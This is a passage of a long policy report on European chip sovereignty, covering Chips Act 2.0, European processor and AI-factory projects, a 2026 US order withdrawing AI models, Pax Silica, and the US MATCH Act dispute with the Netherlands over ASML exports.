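In March 2022 Intel announced two leading-edge factories in Magdeburg, Germany. By June 2023 the planned investment had reached €30 billion, about a third of the €86 billion in the auditors' estimate, with €9.9 billion of German subsidies. Intel, which was losing money, postponed the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, three months after the auditors' warning. Its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told employees that the company had invested too much, too soon, without enough demand. Subsidies had lowered the cost of building the factories but had not created demand for their chips. Wolfspeed, an American maker of power chips, had already shelved a German plant.

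The main surviving project is in Dresden, where TSMC owns 70 percent of the European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC), and Bosch, Infineon and NXP each own 10 percent. The plant will cost more than €10 billion, of which Germany is paying €5 billion. It broke ground in August 2024 and should start production in late 2027. The three minority owners are also likely customers, which Intel lacked in Magdeburg.

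Chipmakers label generations of manufacturing processes in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer ones. The Dresden plant will start at 28 and 22 nanometers and later move to 16 and 12. These processes suit chips for cars and industrial machines but are far behind those used for current AI accelerators. TSMC made Nvidia's 2017 V100 accelerator on a 12-nanometer process, and Nvidia's later H100 performs about eight times as many 16-bit operations per second. With the right equipment, the Dresden plant could make something like a V100, but the high-bandwidth memory and packaging would have to come from elsewhere.

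The EU has one leading-edge factory, Intel's plant in Leixlip, Ireland, which can process about 35,000 wafers a month on Intel's 3-nanometer-class technology. A wafer has room for roughly sixty chips the size of an H100, so the plant could in principle make about two million a month before defects. But Intel uses that capacity for its own products, and although Ireland has jurisdiction over the plant, Intel's managers in California decide what it makes.

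### What Chips Act 2.0 would add

The Commission proposed a replacement for the Act on 3 June 2026. In its evaluation of the Act, it conceded that European sovereignty "has not yet materially improved" and that factories took too long to build. One investment fund for start-ups had used up its €300 million in two years. The proposal also drops a special legal form for joint chip projects that the Act had created and nobody used.

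Chips Act 2.0 would keep the three pillars but do more to create demand and support particular projects. The Commission chose to back European technology directly rather than take a more modest option, which would have improved conditions for investors and relied on attracting foreign chipmakers. That option would mainly have added foreign-owned factories in Europe, as in Dresden. The chosen approach also aims for European ownership, which is much harder to achieve.

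The main instrument is a list of "strategic projects". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2026) describe six areas and give the cost of the main investment for three of them.

| Project | Intended result | Public and private cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced manufacturing | A leading-edge factory with advanced packaging | €20–40 billion |
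| AI chips and systems | Prototype accelerators and complete racks | Not estimated |
| Processor for self-driving cars | A design ready for use by carmakers | Not estimated |
| Memory factory | A pilot line, then volume production | €15–30 billion |
| Leading-edge chip design | AI accelerators, server processors and secure chips | €8–12 billion |
| Weak points in the supply chain | For example, a packaging and testing plant | Not estimated |

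The manufacturing project, which has the highest priority, would be an open foundry, a factory that makes other companies' designs, as TSMC does. Pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033. The AI-chip project would pay for designs, have prototypes made, and build racks that combine the accelerators with memory, networking and software. A neutral facility would then compare the racks on agreed tasks. The tests would show whether a European accelerator works and how fast it is, but volume production would depend on demand.

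AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, but the Commission suggests that the memory factory make a niche product, such as low-power memory or memory built into other chips. If the factory did so, an accelerator designed and made in Europe would still need imported memory.

### Who may take part

Article 16 of the proposal reserves strategic projects for "domestic undertakings" that reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. It limits participation to EU entities, but lets foreign companies take part if that is consistent with the project's aims and with EU security conditions. The manufacturing project will need this exception because no European company has a leading-edge process. The Commission wants "credible technology and manufacturing partners" from abroad.

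A partner of this kind would probably license its process to the European factory. Alsthom was in that position in 1982, when it made rotors under a General Electric license. TSMC or Samsung would be less risky than Intel in this respect because neither is American. But the foreign direct product rule would still apply to the factory because of its American tools, whoever owned the process.

The proposal contains some protection against foreign governments. It would set up a platform where companies share information about their supply chains, and the platform could answer requests for information only from the Commission. A company would have to tell the Commission if a foreign government asked it for such information or ordered it to put certain customers first. The blocking law of 1996 imposes a similar duty to report. The proposal would limit what other governments could learn about European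 chip production, but it would not allow a company to ignore an American export control.

### Demand, procurement and money

Europe has few designers of advanced chips because it has no advanced factory, and it has no advanced factory partly because it has few designers to order from one. The Commission calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem". Chips Act 2.0 tries to solve it by increasing demand. AENEAS's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a summary by a European industry association, lists "demand accelerators" to bring new chips to market faster, more public purchasing of innovative products, and links to the EU's planned data centers. The foundry would also have to consider likely customers' needs when planning its capacity.

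Public procurement is the most direct of these tools, but the proposal makes only limited use of it. A public body buying equipment for essential services or critical infrastructure could consider security of supply as well as price. A grid operator choosing new servers, for instance, could accept a more expensive bid because its chips came from a safer source, but would not have to. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, criticized the measure to encourage trusted chips as too vague for its effects to be assessed. The Board had rejected the first version of the assessment in January 2026, partly because it did not define how much sovereignty the EU wanted for each type of chip.

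The proposal would also limit the permit procedure for favored factories to 12 months. The Commission estimates that design and permits for an advanced plant take 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing countries. Each year of delay adds about 5 percent to the total cost, so the extra time adds about €625 million to a €20 billion factory. Faster permits would help, but the saving is small compared with the €9.9 billion offer that failed to keep Intel in Magdeburg.

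Most of the money is not yet secured. The three projects with estimates would cost between €43 billion and €82 billion, and the Commission can request its share only as part of the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments are still negotiating. This worries chipmakers, and in *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026), the European Semiconductor Industry Association asks for funds reserved for chips. It also wants the EU to judge companies by the research and manufacturing they do in Europe, and to drop rigid restrictions on moving technology within a corporate group. These changes would make the location of the work matter more than the owner's nationality, which is nearly the reverse of Article 16.

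The proposal is at its first reading and needs the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. Parliament's industry committee has the file. The European Parliament research service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) found that the impact assessment contained little about how the plan fits with other EU policies. On 2 December, in *Chips Act 2.0*, the European Committee of the Regions, an advisory body of local politicians, called for simpler procedures. Even if Parliament and the Council agree quickly, no strategic factory could start production before the end of the decade.

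### The €525 million design platform

The Commission started a smaller program, the European Chip Design Platform, on 4 November 2026 under the existing Act. The platform will give start-ups design software, technical support, ready-made circuit blocks and access to factories, which they can rarely afford. European companies earn less than 1 percent of chip design revenue, according to the European Commission's *€525 million investment set to drive new generation of European chip design*.

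About €440 million of the EU's €525 million chip design plan is public money. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €525m plan to tackle Europe's chip design crisis* (2026) reported that a company could get up to €100,000 to test an idea and up to €16 million toward developing a chip for sale. Designing one leading-edge processor costs several hundred million dollars by industry estimates, so these grants are better suited to chips for sensors, cars or small devices than to accelerators that would compete with Nvidia's.

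In May the Commission was still negotiating with the main suppliers of design software, whose products are largely American. The platform will also support free, open-source design software, but professional designers of advanced chips still depend on the commercial tools. The platform should therefore lead to more European chip designs and, at least at first, more European users of American software.

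### European processors

Europe's best-known processor project is Rhea1, from the French company SiPearl. It came out of the European Processor Initiative, which the EU began funding in 2018 to equip its supercomputers. Rhea1 is a general-purpose processor, not an accelerator, with 80 cores and built-in high-bandwidth memory. TSMC makes it in Taiwan on a 6-nanometer process. Supercomputers use general-purpose processors to run ordinary programs and manage data, while accelerators do most of the arithmetic.

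JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, is Europe's fastest supercomputer. It has about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators, which together perform about 10^18 high-precision operations per second. Its designers also planned a separate section with roughly 2,600 of SiPearl's Rhea1 chips, which would perform about 5×10^15, or half a percent as many. JUPITER opened in September 2025 without that section because Rhea1 was years late, and SiPearl had only sent the design to TSMC for manufacturing that summer.

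SiPearl also licenses its processor cores from Arm, a British company with a Japanese majority owner. In 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell the most powerful cores in this family to the Chinese technology company Alibaba because it expected the British and American governments to refuse export licenses. A European processor can thus be subject to foreign export rules even before TSMC starts making it.

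The DARE project, whose name stands for Digital Autonomy with RISC-V in Europe, avoids this dependence. RISC-V is an open standard for the basic instructions that a processor carries out, and anyone may use it without a license. DARE began in March 2025 with €240 million for its first three years and 38 partners, led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. It set out to develop three chips for supercomputers:

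- a general-purpose processor from Codasip, a German company that put itself up for sale a few months later
- an accelerator for scientific calculations from Openchip of Spain
- an accelerator for running AI models from Axelera AI of the Netherlands

These projects are in development and have not produced a finished chip to compare with Nvidia's. Their designers will also need a foreign factory to make any chip below 10 nanometers.

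Axelera sells an AI chip, Metis, which TSMC makes on a 12-nanometer process. Metis performs about 210 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, roughly a tenth of what Nvidia's H100 can do and a twentieth of what its B200, the main accelerator of 2025, can do. Metis is designed to run trained models inside cameras, robots and shop equipment, so it costs far less than those chips and draws a few watts instead of hundreds. Axelera's next chip, Europa, is about three times as fast as Metis. Neither chip has the high-bandwidth memory or the fast links between thousands of chips needed to train a large model.

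VSORA, a French start-up, has come closest to matching Nvidia's accelerators. Its Jotunn8 chip, designed to answer users' queries in data centers, has a stated speed of 3,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about 70 percent of that of Nvidia's B200. TSMC makes this chip too. Nvidia's hold on software matters more than stated speed, and Nvidia had announced a faster generation, Rubin, for 2026. European companies have shown that they can design a competitive accelerator but have yet to sell one in large numbers.

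### AI factories and gigafactories

The EU's AI factories are public supercomputers with staff, data and support services, where researchers and start-ups can train models cheaply or for free. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, had chosen 19 of them in 16 countries by October 2025. The factories run on American accelerators. MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona and JUPITER use Nvidia's, and LUMI in Finland uses AMD's. AMD is also due to supply the accelerators for Alice Recoque, a large supercomputer in France.

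The Commission's AI Continent plan of April 2025 proposed up to five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 of the newest AI chips. That is roughly four times as many as JUPITER has, and enough for a frontier training run. Each gigafactory would cost €3–5 billion, and a €20 billion European fund would help pay for them. By June 2025, companies and governments in 16 countries had submitted 76 proposals for sites that would together use at least three million accelerators.

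Under the Commission's funding plan, the EU would cover up to 17 percent of the cost of the gigafactories' computing equipment, the host countries would at least match that, and private investors would provide the rest. The EU amended EuroHPC's founding regulation in January 2026 to allow this. None of the gigafactories was running when the Commission proposed Chips Act 2.0 in June 2026.

For now, the plans also mean large orders for American companies. In a joint trade statement of August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. At $35,000 each, that would be more than a million accelerators, twice as many as five gigafactories need. The EU also promised to work toward American-style security rules to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern", and the United States said it would help chip exports to the EU once those rules were in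 place. Needing American chips for its data centers thus gave the EU a reason to cooperate on export denial.

Private European operators face the same choice of chips. In June 2025, the AI developer Mistral announced a data center near Paris with 18,000 Nvidia accelerators. The site and the operator are French, but Mistral will have to go back to Nvidia for its next generation of chips.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

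On the same day as Chips Act 2.0, the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act to encourage data center construction. The AI Continent plan had set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. The plan also called for secure, EU-based cloud services for the most sensitive public uses.

The two proposals are meant to support each other. New data centers would need accelerators, and Chips Act 2.0 would help European companies design them. Both include a "grand challenge", a large research competition, to develop European processors and accelerators for cloud and AI services. The Commission wants these chips to come from European factories only "where appropriate", which would allow TSMC to make them.

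The data centers will almost certainly be ready first. An operator can build one in about two years, whereas a European foundry might start pilot production in 2030 at the earliest. Operators who want to open in 2028 will buy Nvidia or AMD chips and write their software for those chips, which will make it harder to move them to European chips later. The Commission could reduce this risk by reserving part of each public data center for European accelerators, much as JUPITER's designers reserved a section for Rhea1.

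### How much control Europe has

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu also measured the three kinds of sovereignty they distinguished. They examined the offerings of the world's nine largest cloud companies and recorded which territory the AI chips were in, who operated the data centers and who supplied the accelerators. The New York Times published counts from their research in June 2025. American companies operated 87 of the 132 computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. Only 32 countries had any hubs, and most of the chips came from Nvidia.

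European control looks weaker with each step up the supply chain. Several EU countries host AI data centers, but few of the operators and almost none of the accelerators are European. The study leaves out public supercomputers such as JUPITER and companies' private clusters, so it understates what European governments control. It also counts sites rather than chips, so a small site in Frankfurt counts the same as an enormous one in Virginia, which may make Europe's share look too large. But the Commission's sales-based figure of 96 percent supports the study's finding on accelerators.

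The table shows which kind of control each European program would provide.

| Program | Data center in Europe | European operator | European chip design | Factory in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC plant in Dresden | – | – | – | Yes, but TSMC owns 70% |
| Open foundry in Chips Act 2.0 | – | – | – | Planned, 2030–2033 |
| AI-chip project in Chips Act 2.0 | – | – | Planned | – |
| Chip Design Platform | – | – | Yes, with mostly American tools | – |
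| Rhea1, DARE and Axelera | – | – | Yes | No |
| AI factories | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gigafactories | Planned | Planned | No | No |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Planned | Planned for sensitive uses | Research only | – |

### Japan and South Korea

Japan is trying to do what Chips Act 2.0 proposes, and it started earlier. In 2022 eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus to make 2-nanometer chips for outside customers. Rapidus built a factory in Chitose, Hokkaido, produced its first working test transistors in July 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. The government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion by 2025 and planned to raise this to ¥2.9 trillion, roughly €16 billion. The factory and owners are Japanese, but the manufacturing process comes from IBM, so American officials could restrict Rapidus through both IBM's license and the chipmaking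 machines. Its bigger problem may be finding enough customers to fill the plant, which Intel failed to do for Magdeburg. Japan has also subsidized a TSMC-led plant in Kumamoto, similar to the one in Dresden, which makes older chip types and began production in late 2024.

South Korea has more of the chip supply chain than any European country. Besides its memory makers and Samsung's leading-edge factories, it has two start-ups that design accelerators for running AI models, Rebellions and FuriosaAI. Samsung makes Rebellions' newest chip, the Rebel-Quad, on a 4-nanometer process with Korean memory. On paper it is about as fast as an H100. FuriosaAI turned down an $800 million takeover offer from Meta in 2025 and began volume production of its chip, RNGD, in early 2026. TSMC makes RNGD, which performs about a quarter as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 but uses much less power.

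Rebellions shows that an American ally can design an accelerator, make it and supply its memory at home, although Samsung's factories need American tools. But Korean buyers still rely on Nvidia. In October 2025 the government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver agreed to take more than 260,000 Nvidia accelerators.

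## The model cutoff, Pax Silica and the MATCH Act, 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced an American company to withdraw two AI models from customers around the world. Eleven days later the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington to sign Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains. On the same trip he lobbied against the MATCH Act, a bill that would put Dutch exports of chipmaking tools under American control unless the Netherlands adopted American rules. By early December the bill had drawn objections from the Dutch government and parliament, the French president and the European Commission.

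### The June order

The models were the two most advanced that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, offered. The Commerce Department used its export-control powers against them, and Anthropic restored access to them on 1 July, after nineteen days. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, judged in October that the result was a licensing system in practice.

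American export law covers software and technology as well as goods. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions under it from the usual public rulemaking and court review, so the department can act quickly and companies have little room to object. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. A company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to withdraw a product from everyone, which may be why an export control cut off American customers' access to the models as well.

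The department used a law meant to keep technology from rivals to decide whether a model could be sold at all. In the EU, the AI Act governs that question, but its enforcement powers were not yet in effect and cover only the EU market. The American order took effect in every country where Anthropic had customers.

The EU took the matter up with the White House. The cutoff strengthened the case in Europe for technology outside American control, although the Commission had proposed Chips Act 2.0 nine days earlier. European chips would not have kept the models available. Customers use Anthropic's models over the internet without holding a copy, so a French company running French accelerators in its own data center would have lost access along with everyone else. Only a model that Europeans control, such as one of Mistral's, or an openly published model that they had already downloaded would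 have kept working. Chips matter indirectly, because a European developer needs many of them to train a model good enough to replace an American one.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a group of allied and friendly governments. Its signatories promise to work together across the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centers and models. They also promise to reduce their dependence on suppliers who might coerce them and to keep sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration is political, with no common control list like CoCom's, and no member can veto another's exports.

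Japan and South Korea have joined, and Taiwan has endorsed the group without signing. Tom's Hardware reported that the Netherlands had taken part since December as a "non-signing partner", so Sjoerdsma's signature in June formalized an existing role. The EU also signed in late June, despite objections from France, which has long wanted Europe to depend less on American technology.

Sjoerdsma said that governments had a common responsibility to prevent supply chain disruptions, according to *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* (Sterling and Alper, Reuters). The Dutch had experienced such a disruption the previous autumn, when China's ban on Nexperia's exports left carmakers short of chips. Signing also required little, because the EU already expected to buy American accelerators in large numbers and had promised in 2025 to work toward American-style security rules,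 and the declaration did not oblige anyone to refuse a particular sale.

The Dutch signature was a success for the State Department, since the Netherlands has the only supplier of EUV machines, but it did not settle the disagreement over ASML's older machines. On the same visit, Sjoerdsma met the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and members of Congress, and told reporters that the two countries shared the goal of keeping sensitive technology out of dangerous hands. He objected to "cooperation by force". The MATCH Act would replace a voluntary arrangement with a deadline and a penalty.

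### How the MATCH Act would work

Members of the House of Representatives introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026. Four senators, two from each party, followed on 13 April with the US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). They included Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. The Senate bill works in stages.

Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State departments would list the equipment and factories it covers. A tool qualifies if China and the other "countries of concern" cannot make enough of it to meet 75 percent of their current demand, or cannot make a version that a chipmaker elsewhere would be as willing to buy as the market leader's. Officials would make this comparison as of the day the bill became law, so a tool could stay on the list after Chinese companies had learned to make it.

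Some equipment is on the list whatever the comparison shows, including every immersion DUV machine, the tools that make the vertical connections in stacked memory, and the cryogenic etching tools used for flash memory. No licenses would be available for sending this equipment to factories in China, including those that make simple chips for washing machines. The exception is existing factories owned by companies from outside the countries of concern, such as TSMC's plant in Nanjing.

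A second, stricter set of controls would apply to Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips and to all plants belonging to SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It would also apply to every Chinese maker of chipmaking tools, and to the subsidiaries and joint-venture partners of all these companies. These plants could not receive anything covered by American export law. The bill defines that coverage as broadly as the December 2024 rule did, so a foreign product containing one ordinary chip would count. Foreign engineers could not service machines at the plants either, and servicing would include remote help, training and software updates.

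American diplomats would meanwhile ask allied governments to adopt the same controls. After 150 days, officials would have to certify, for each allied country that makes such tools, either that it had matched the American controls or that diplomacy had failed and further delay would harm national security. In the second case, the Commerce Department would have to extend American jurisdiction to that country's exports through the foreign direct product rule, limits on American components, or both. If the country later matched the controls, the American controls on its exports could be removed.

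The department already has the legal power to do most of this. In 2024 it chose to exempt 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, from its rules on chipmaking tools. The bill would take away much of that choice. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered on 22 April, lists removing such exemptions as one way to bring an ally's equipment under control.

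If the Dutch government let the deadline pass, ASML could still build an immersion machine in Veldhoven and get a Dutch license to send it to a Chinese factory. But it would also need an American license, which officials would refuse, and it would have to stop repairing the machines it had already sold to SMIC. If it shipped the new machine anyway, it would risk fines and the loss of its American parts.

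### The House and Senate versions

The committee softened the original text of the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026).

| | Senate bill | House bill as introduced | House committee text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for listing tools and factories | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
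| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| License applications | Refused | Refused | Normally refused |
| Chinese companies named in the opening findings | 5 | 15 | None |
| What triggers American control of an ally's exports | Officials certify that diplomacy with that ally has failed | Automatic unless officials certify that all allies have matched | Automatic unless officials certify that all allies have matched |
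| Expiry | None | After five years | After five years |

The ten additional companies in the first House text all make chipmaking equipment. The committee text names no companies in its findings and leaves officials to identify the factories. License applications face a "presumption of denial", but officials can still approve an unusual case. Tom's Hardware reported that a mid-April revision had eased the threat to ASML's maintenance contracts, which the original servicing ban would have ended. The committee text still requires a license for all servicing at the listed factories.

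The most important difference between the two texts is what triggers American control over allies' exports. Under the Senate text, control begins only when officials formally declare that diplomacy has failed. An administration that wanted to keep negotiating could withhold that declaration, although it would miss a legal deadline. The House text gives allies more time, but control begins automatically when that time runs out. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the Netherlands would have until 30 May 2027 under the Senate text, or 28 August with the extension. Under the House committee's text, it would have until 28 August, or 27 October with the extension.

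Under both texts, an ally can adopt other policies with "the same practical effect". This matters for the Netherlands, whose law works differently. In May, Sjoerdsma explained in written answers to the Dutch parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), that Dutch controls are based on the EU's dual-use regulation. Under it, Dutch officials judge each application on its merits, without singling out a country, and an export control is not an export ban. The Netherlands therefore could not easily announce that it would refuse every application from China. It could refuse them one at a time, as it has done with EUV machines, but a company might challenge the refusals in court if the government had decided them in advance.

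Matching the American rules would also give the Dutch government back less control than the September 2024 arrangement did, because American officials would keep monitoring allies. If they decided that an ally had "materially weakened" its controls, they would have to reimpose their own within 60 days. Under the House committee's version, an ally's handling of license applications can count as weakening, so a Dutch minister who approved too many sales could bring back American jurisdiction.

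### The sponsors' case

The sponsors want to close two gaps, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. First, many current controls apply to listed companies, which can buy through unlisted subsidiaries and front companies. A countrywide ban on the most important tools would apply regardless of the buyer. Second, controls differ between countries, so a Dutch or Japanese company can sell or service a machine in China when an American competitor cannot. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, complained that this "puts American companies last."

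ASML's sales to China more than tripled between 2022 and 2024 while American rules were tightening, which is good evidence for the second gap. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China cannot make advanced chips without foreign tools and probably will not be able to for years.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose supporting statement the sponsors published, said that China had used loopholes to buy advanced tools worth hundreds of billions of dollars. That is probably too high, because China's purchases from the five largest toolmakers came to $38 billion in 2024, including ordinary tools. He also said, more plausibly, that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China, which helps explain why Dutch governments have moved more slowly than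 the US government wanted.

The bill's supporters disagree somewhat about the purpose of the deadline. Andy Kim, a Democrat, stressed diplomacy, and the Senate text calls an agreement with allies the most sustainable path. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank that supports the bill, said it would "hold our allies' feet to the fire". The events of 1998 and 2023 suggest that a threat can produce an agreement without being carried out. The 1982 pipeline sanctions show the risk of carrying out such a threat, and the House text would make doing so almost automatic.

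### ASML's argument

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster, according to a POLITICO report summarized in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chief executive Christophe Fouquet had given a similar warning in the spring. World Trade Scanner's *Dutch Trade Minister to Visit China Amid ASML Export Curbs*, citing Reuters, reports that the DUV machines ASML sells to China use technology from 2015, eight chip generations ago.

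The warning is plausible. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to struggle with an unproven domestic machine, and toolmakers improve mainly by working with customers who use their machines every day. A ban would give Chinese toolmakers all those customers at once. The 1960s embargo on wide steel pipe similarly led the Soviet Union to build its own mills. China's work on EUV machines, which ASML has never been able to sell there, is further evidence. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

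The Shenzhen machine is also evidence for the sponsors' case. More than six years after the Dutch let ASML's EUV license lapse, China had a prototype but was not producing chips with EUV, while TSMC was using EUV to make chips for the whole world. China's government was funding domestic toolmaking long before the MATCH Act and would probably not stop if the bill failed. ASML's sales therefore affect how fast Chinese toolmakers improve more than whether they try. The age of the DUV machines is little reassurance, since SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips on machines of that generation.

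The two sides are partly talking about different periods. A ban on tools and servicing would reduce China's output of advanced chips within a few years, as machines wore out and factories could not expand. ASML's warning concerns what Chinese toolmakers might achieve after that. There is reason to accept a stronger Chinese tool industry in the 2030s if the next few years of AI development matter most, but not if the competition will be long. Neither ASML nor the sponsors have published an estimate of how many years a ban would set Chinese chipmakers back or move Chinese toolmakers ahead, so it is hard to judge the trade more precisely.

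ASML is an interested party. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, close to the company's whole business in China. Sjoerdsma told MPs that ASML might be unable to do business there at all. The Senate text would leave it some customers, such as foreign-owned plants and companies outside the named groups that buy simpler, non-immersion machines. But the five named companies include China's largest chipmakers, and the ban covers immersion machines everywhere else.

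### Pressure from China

China's commerce ministry warned in April that the American bills would "severely disrupt" global chip supply chains, according to The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment*. China can also take countermeasures under its decree against foreign extraterritorial laws, which provides for a list of foreign organizations and people who help apply such laws. Sjoerdsma (2026) described the decree to the Dutch parliament in June, in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, and noted that the Chinese countermeasures could themselves be extraterritorial.

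If the MATCH Act passed, ASML could therefore break American law by repairing a machine in Shanghai, or face Chinese penalties for refusing. Dresser-France was in a similar position in 1982, but its conflicting orders came from two allies, and France had jurisdiction over its factory. China has no comparable power over ASML's factories in the Netherlands, but it can punish the company's Chinese subsidiary and staff, or stop exports that Dutch industry needs, as it did over Nexperia. An MP also asked whether a servicing ban would force ASML to break its contracts. Sjoerdsma replied only that the effect would depend on the detailed rules and exceptions.

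### Resistance in November and December

The Dutch government had objected from the start. The prime minister, the foreign minister and Sjoerdsma raised the bill during the Dutch king and queen's visit to the United States in the spring. They held that each country is responsible for its own export controls. They accepted American concerns about advanced chip technology and pointed to the Dutch controls already in place. When MPs asked in June whether Dutch or European law could protect companies, Sjoerdsma said that EU law offered several ways to soften the effect of foreign extraterritorial rules, but he would not speculate about using them.

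The blocking law of 1996 is the best known of these, but the EU also has an anti-coercion regulation, in force since the end of 2023, which allows tariffs and other countermeasures when a foreign government uses trade restrictions to force the EU or a member state to change a policy. The MATCH Act fits that description unusually well, because the bill states which Dutch policy must change and by when. Member governments would have to agree by a qualified majority that coercion had taken place, and any countermeasure would endanger the supply of American accelerators that Europe's data centers depend on.

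Resistance to the bill grew in the autumn as it gained support in Washington. Press reports in November had linked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Nvidia sells chips, not the machines the bill covers, but the reports made lawmakers more willing to support measures against China generally. On 18 November the Dutch foreign ministry told POLITICO that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

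EU trade ministers met in Brussels on 30 November, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined them by video, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026). After the meeting, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised concerns about the bill and sided with the Dutch. His position, as worded in the headline of The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML's China business* (2026), was that controls should be agreed, not imposed. He also called the EU's own controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

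Šefčovič's claim about leakage is true only if leakage means illegal shipments, and the sponsors have offered little evidence of those against ASML. Their main complaint is about sales and repairs that Dutch law permits. The EU and the United States disagree about which of these should be allowed, so better enforcement of the present rules would not settle the dispute.

France joined the Dutch campaign two days later. Standing beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris, Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten called the restrictions "extremely unwise". In the letter to Congress made public on 3 December, members of the Dutch parliament warned that the United States risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reported. ASML had already made the same argument. Jetten then announced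 that he would appeal to Congress directly, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

In 1982 European governments reacted to an order Reagan had already given, and the companies had turbines to deliver. This time the governments are trying to stop a law before it passes, and none has said it would order ASML to ignore the law. Such an order would be riskier than the one Britain gave John Brown, because ASML depends on American parts for every machine it makes. Its main protection may be that the United States needs those machines too. A penalty that stopped ASML's production would soon hold back the American chip industry, so American officials would have good reason to prefer a settlement to a denial order.

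### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, in a session on more than twenty export-control bills. By June it had 19 Republican and nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate version went to the Banking Committee. On 5 December the bill was still a proposal, and the Dutch government expected a decisive vote in Congress soon.

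Congress could pass the MATCH Act alone or attach it to the annual defense bill, as it did with the Nord Stream 2 sanctions in 2019. The defense bill is easier for a measure with support in both parties, because Congress passes one every year and presidents seldom veto it. The House and Senate would first have to settle whether allies get 150 days or 240, and whether the United States would then automatically control their exports.

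## What European chips would change in export denial and training oversight

European governments want chips that Washington cannot cut off, but American law would apply to nearly every chip they now plan to make. They could reduce American control in stages. European companies already design chips that TSMC makes, a European factory could make them in the 2030s, and Europe might eventually replace the American tools and software that every leading-edge factory uses. European data centers are already installing American accelerators, which could train models far above the legal thresholds years before a European factory opens.

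### A European chip made by TSMC

TSMC makes chips for VSORA, Axelera and SiPearl, but none of these companies sells an accelerator built for large training runs. Given how late SiPearl's first processor was, a European training chip will probably not sell in volume before the end of the decade.

A European chip made by TSMC falls under the American foreign direct product rule if it is powerful enough, because TSMC uses American tools. Officials score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. VSORA's Jotunn8 performs 3,200 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 25,600 points. An H100 scores 15,800, and the October 2023 rules set the main threshold for data-center chips at 4,800. VSORA can sell Jotunn8 in France without an American license but would need one to sell it in China. The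 November 2026 limit on renting computing power to Chinese-owned companies would probably apply too. That limit is 12 million points, or about 470 Jotunn8s.

Washington could stop TSMC from supplying a European chip designer, as it did with Huawei in 2020. Taiwan's government could also block exports, and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory could refuse to sell. Shortages are more likely than political decisions to limit supply, because a European newcomer would compete with other small designers for the little memory and packaging capacity that the big American buyers leave.

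### The same chip made in Europe

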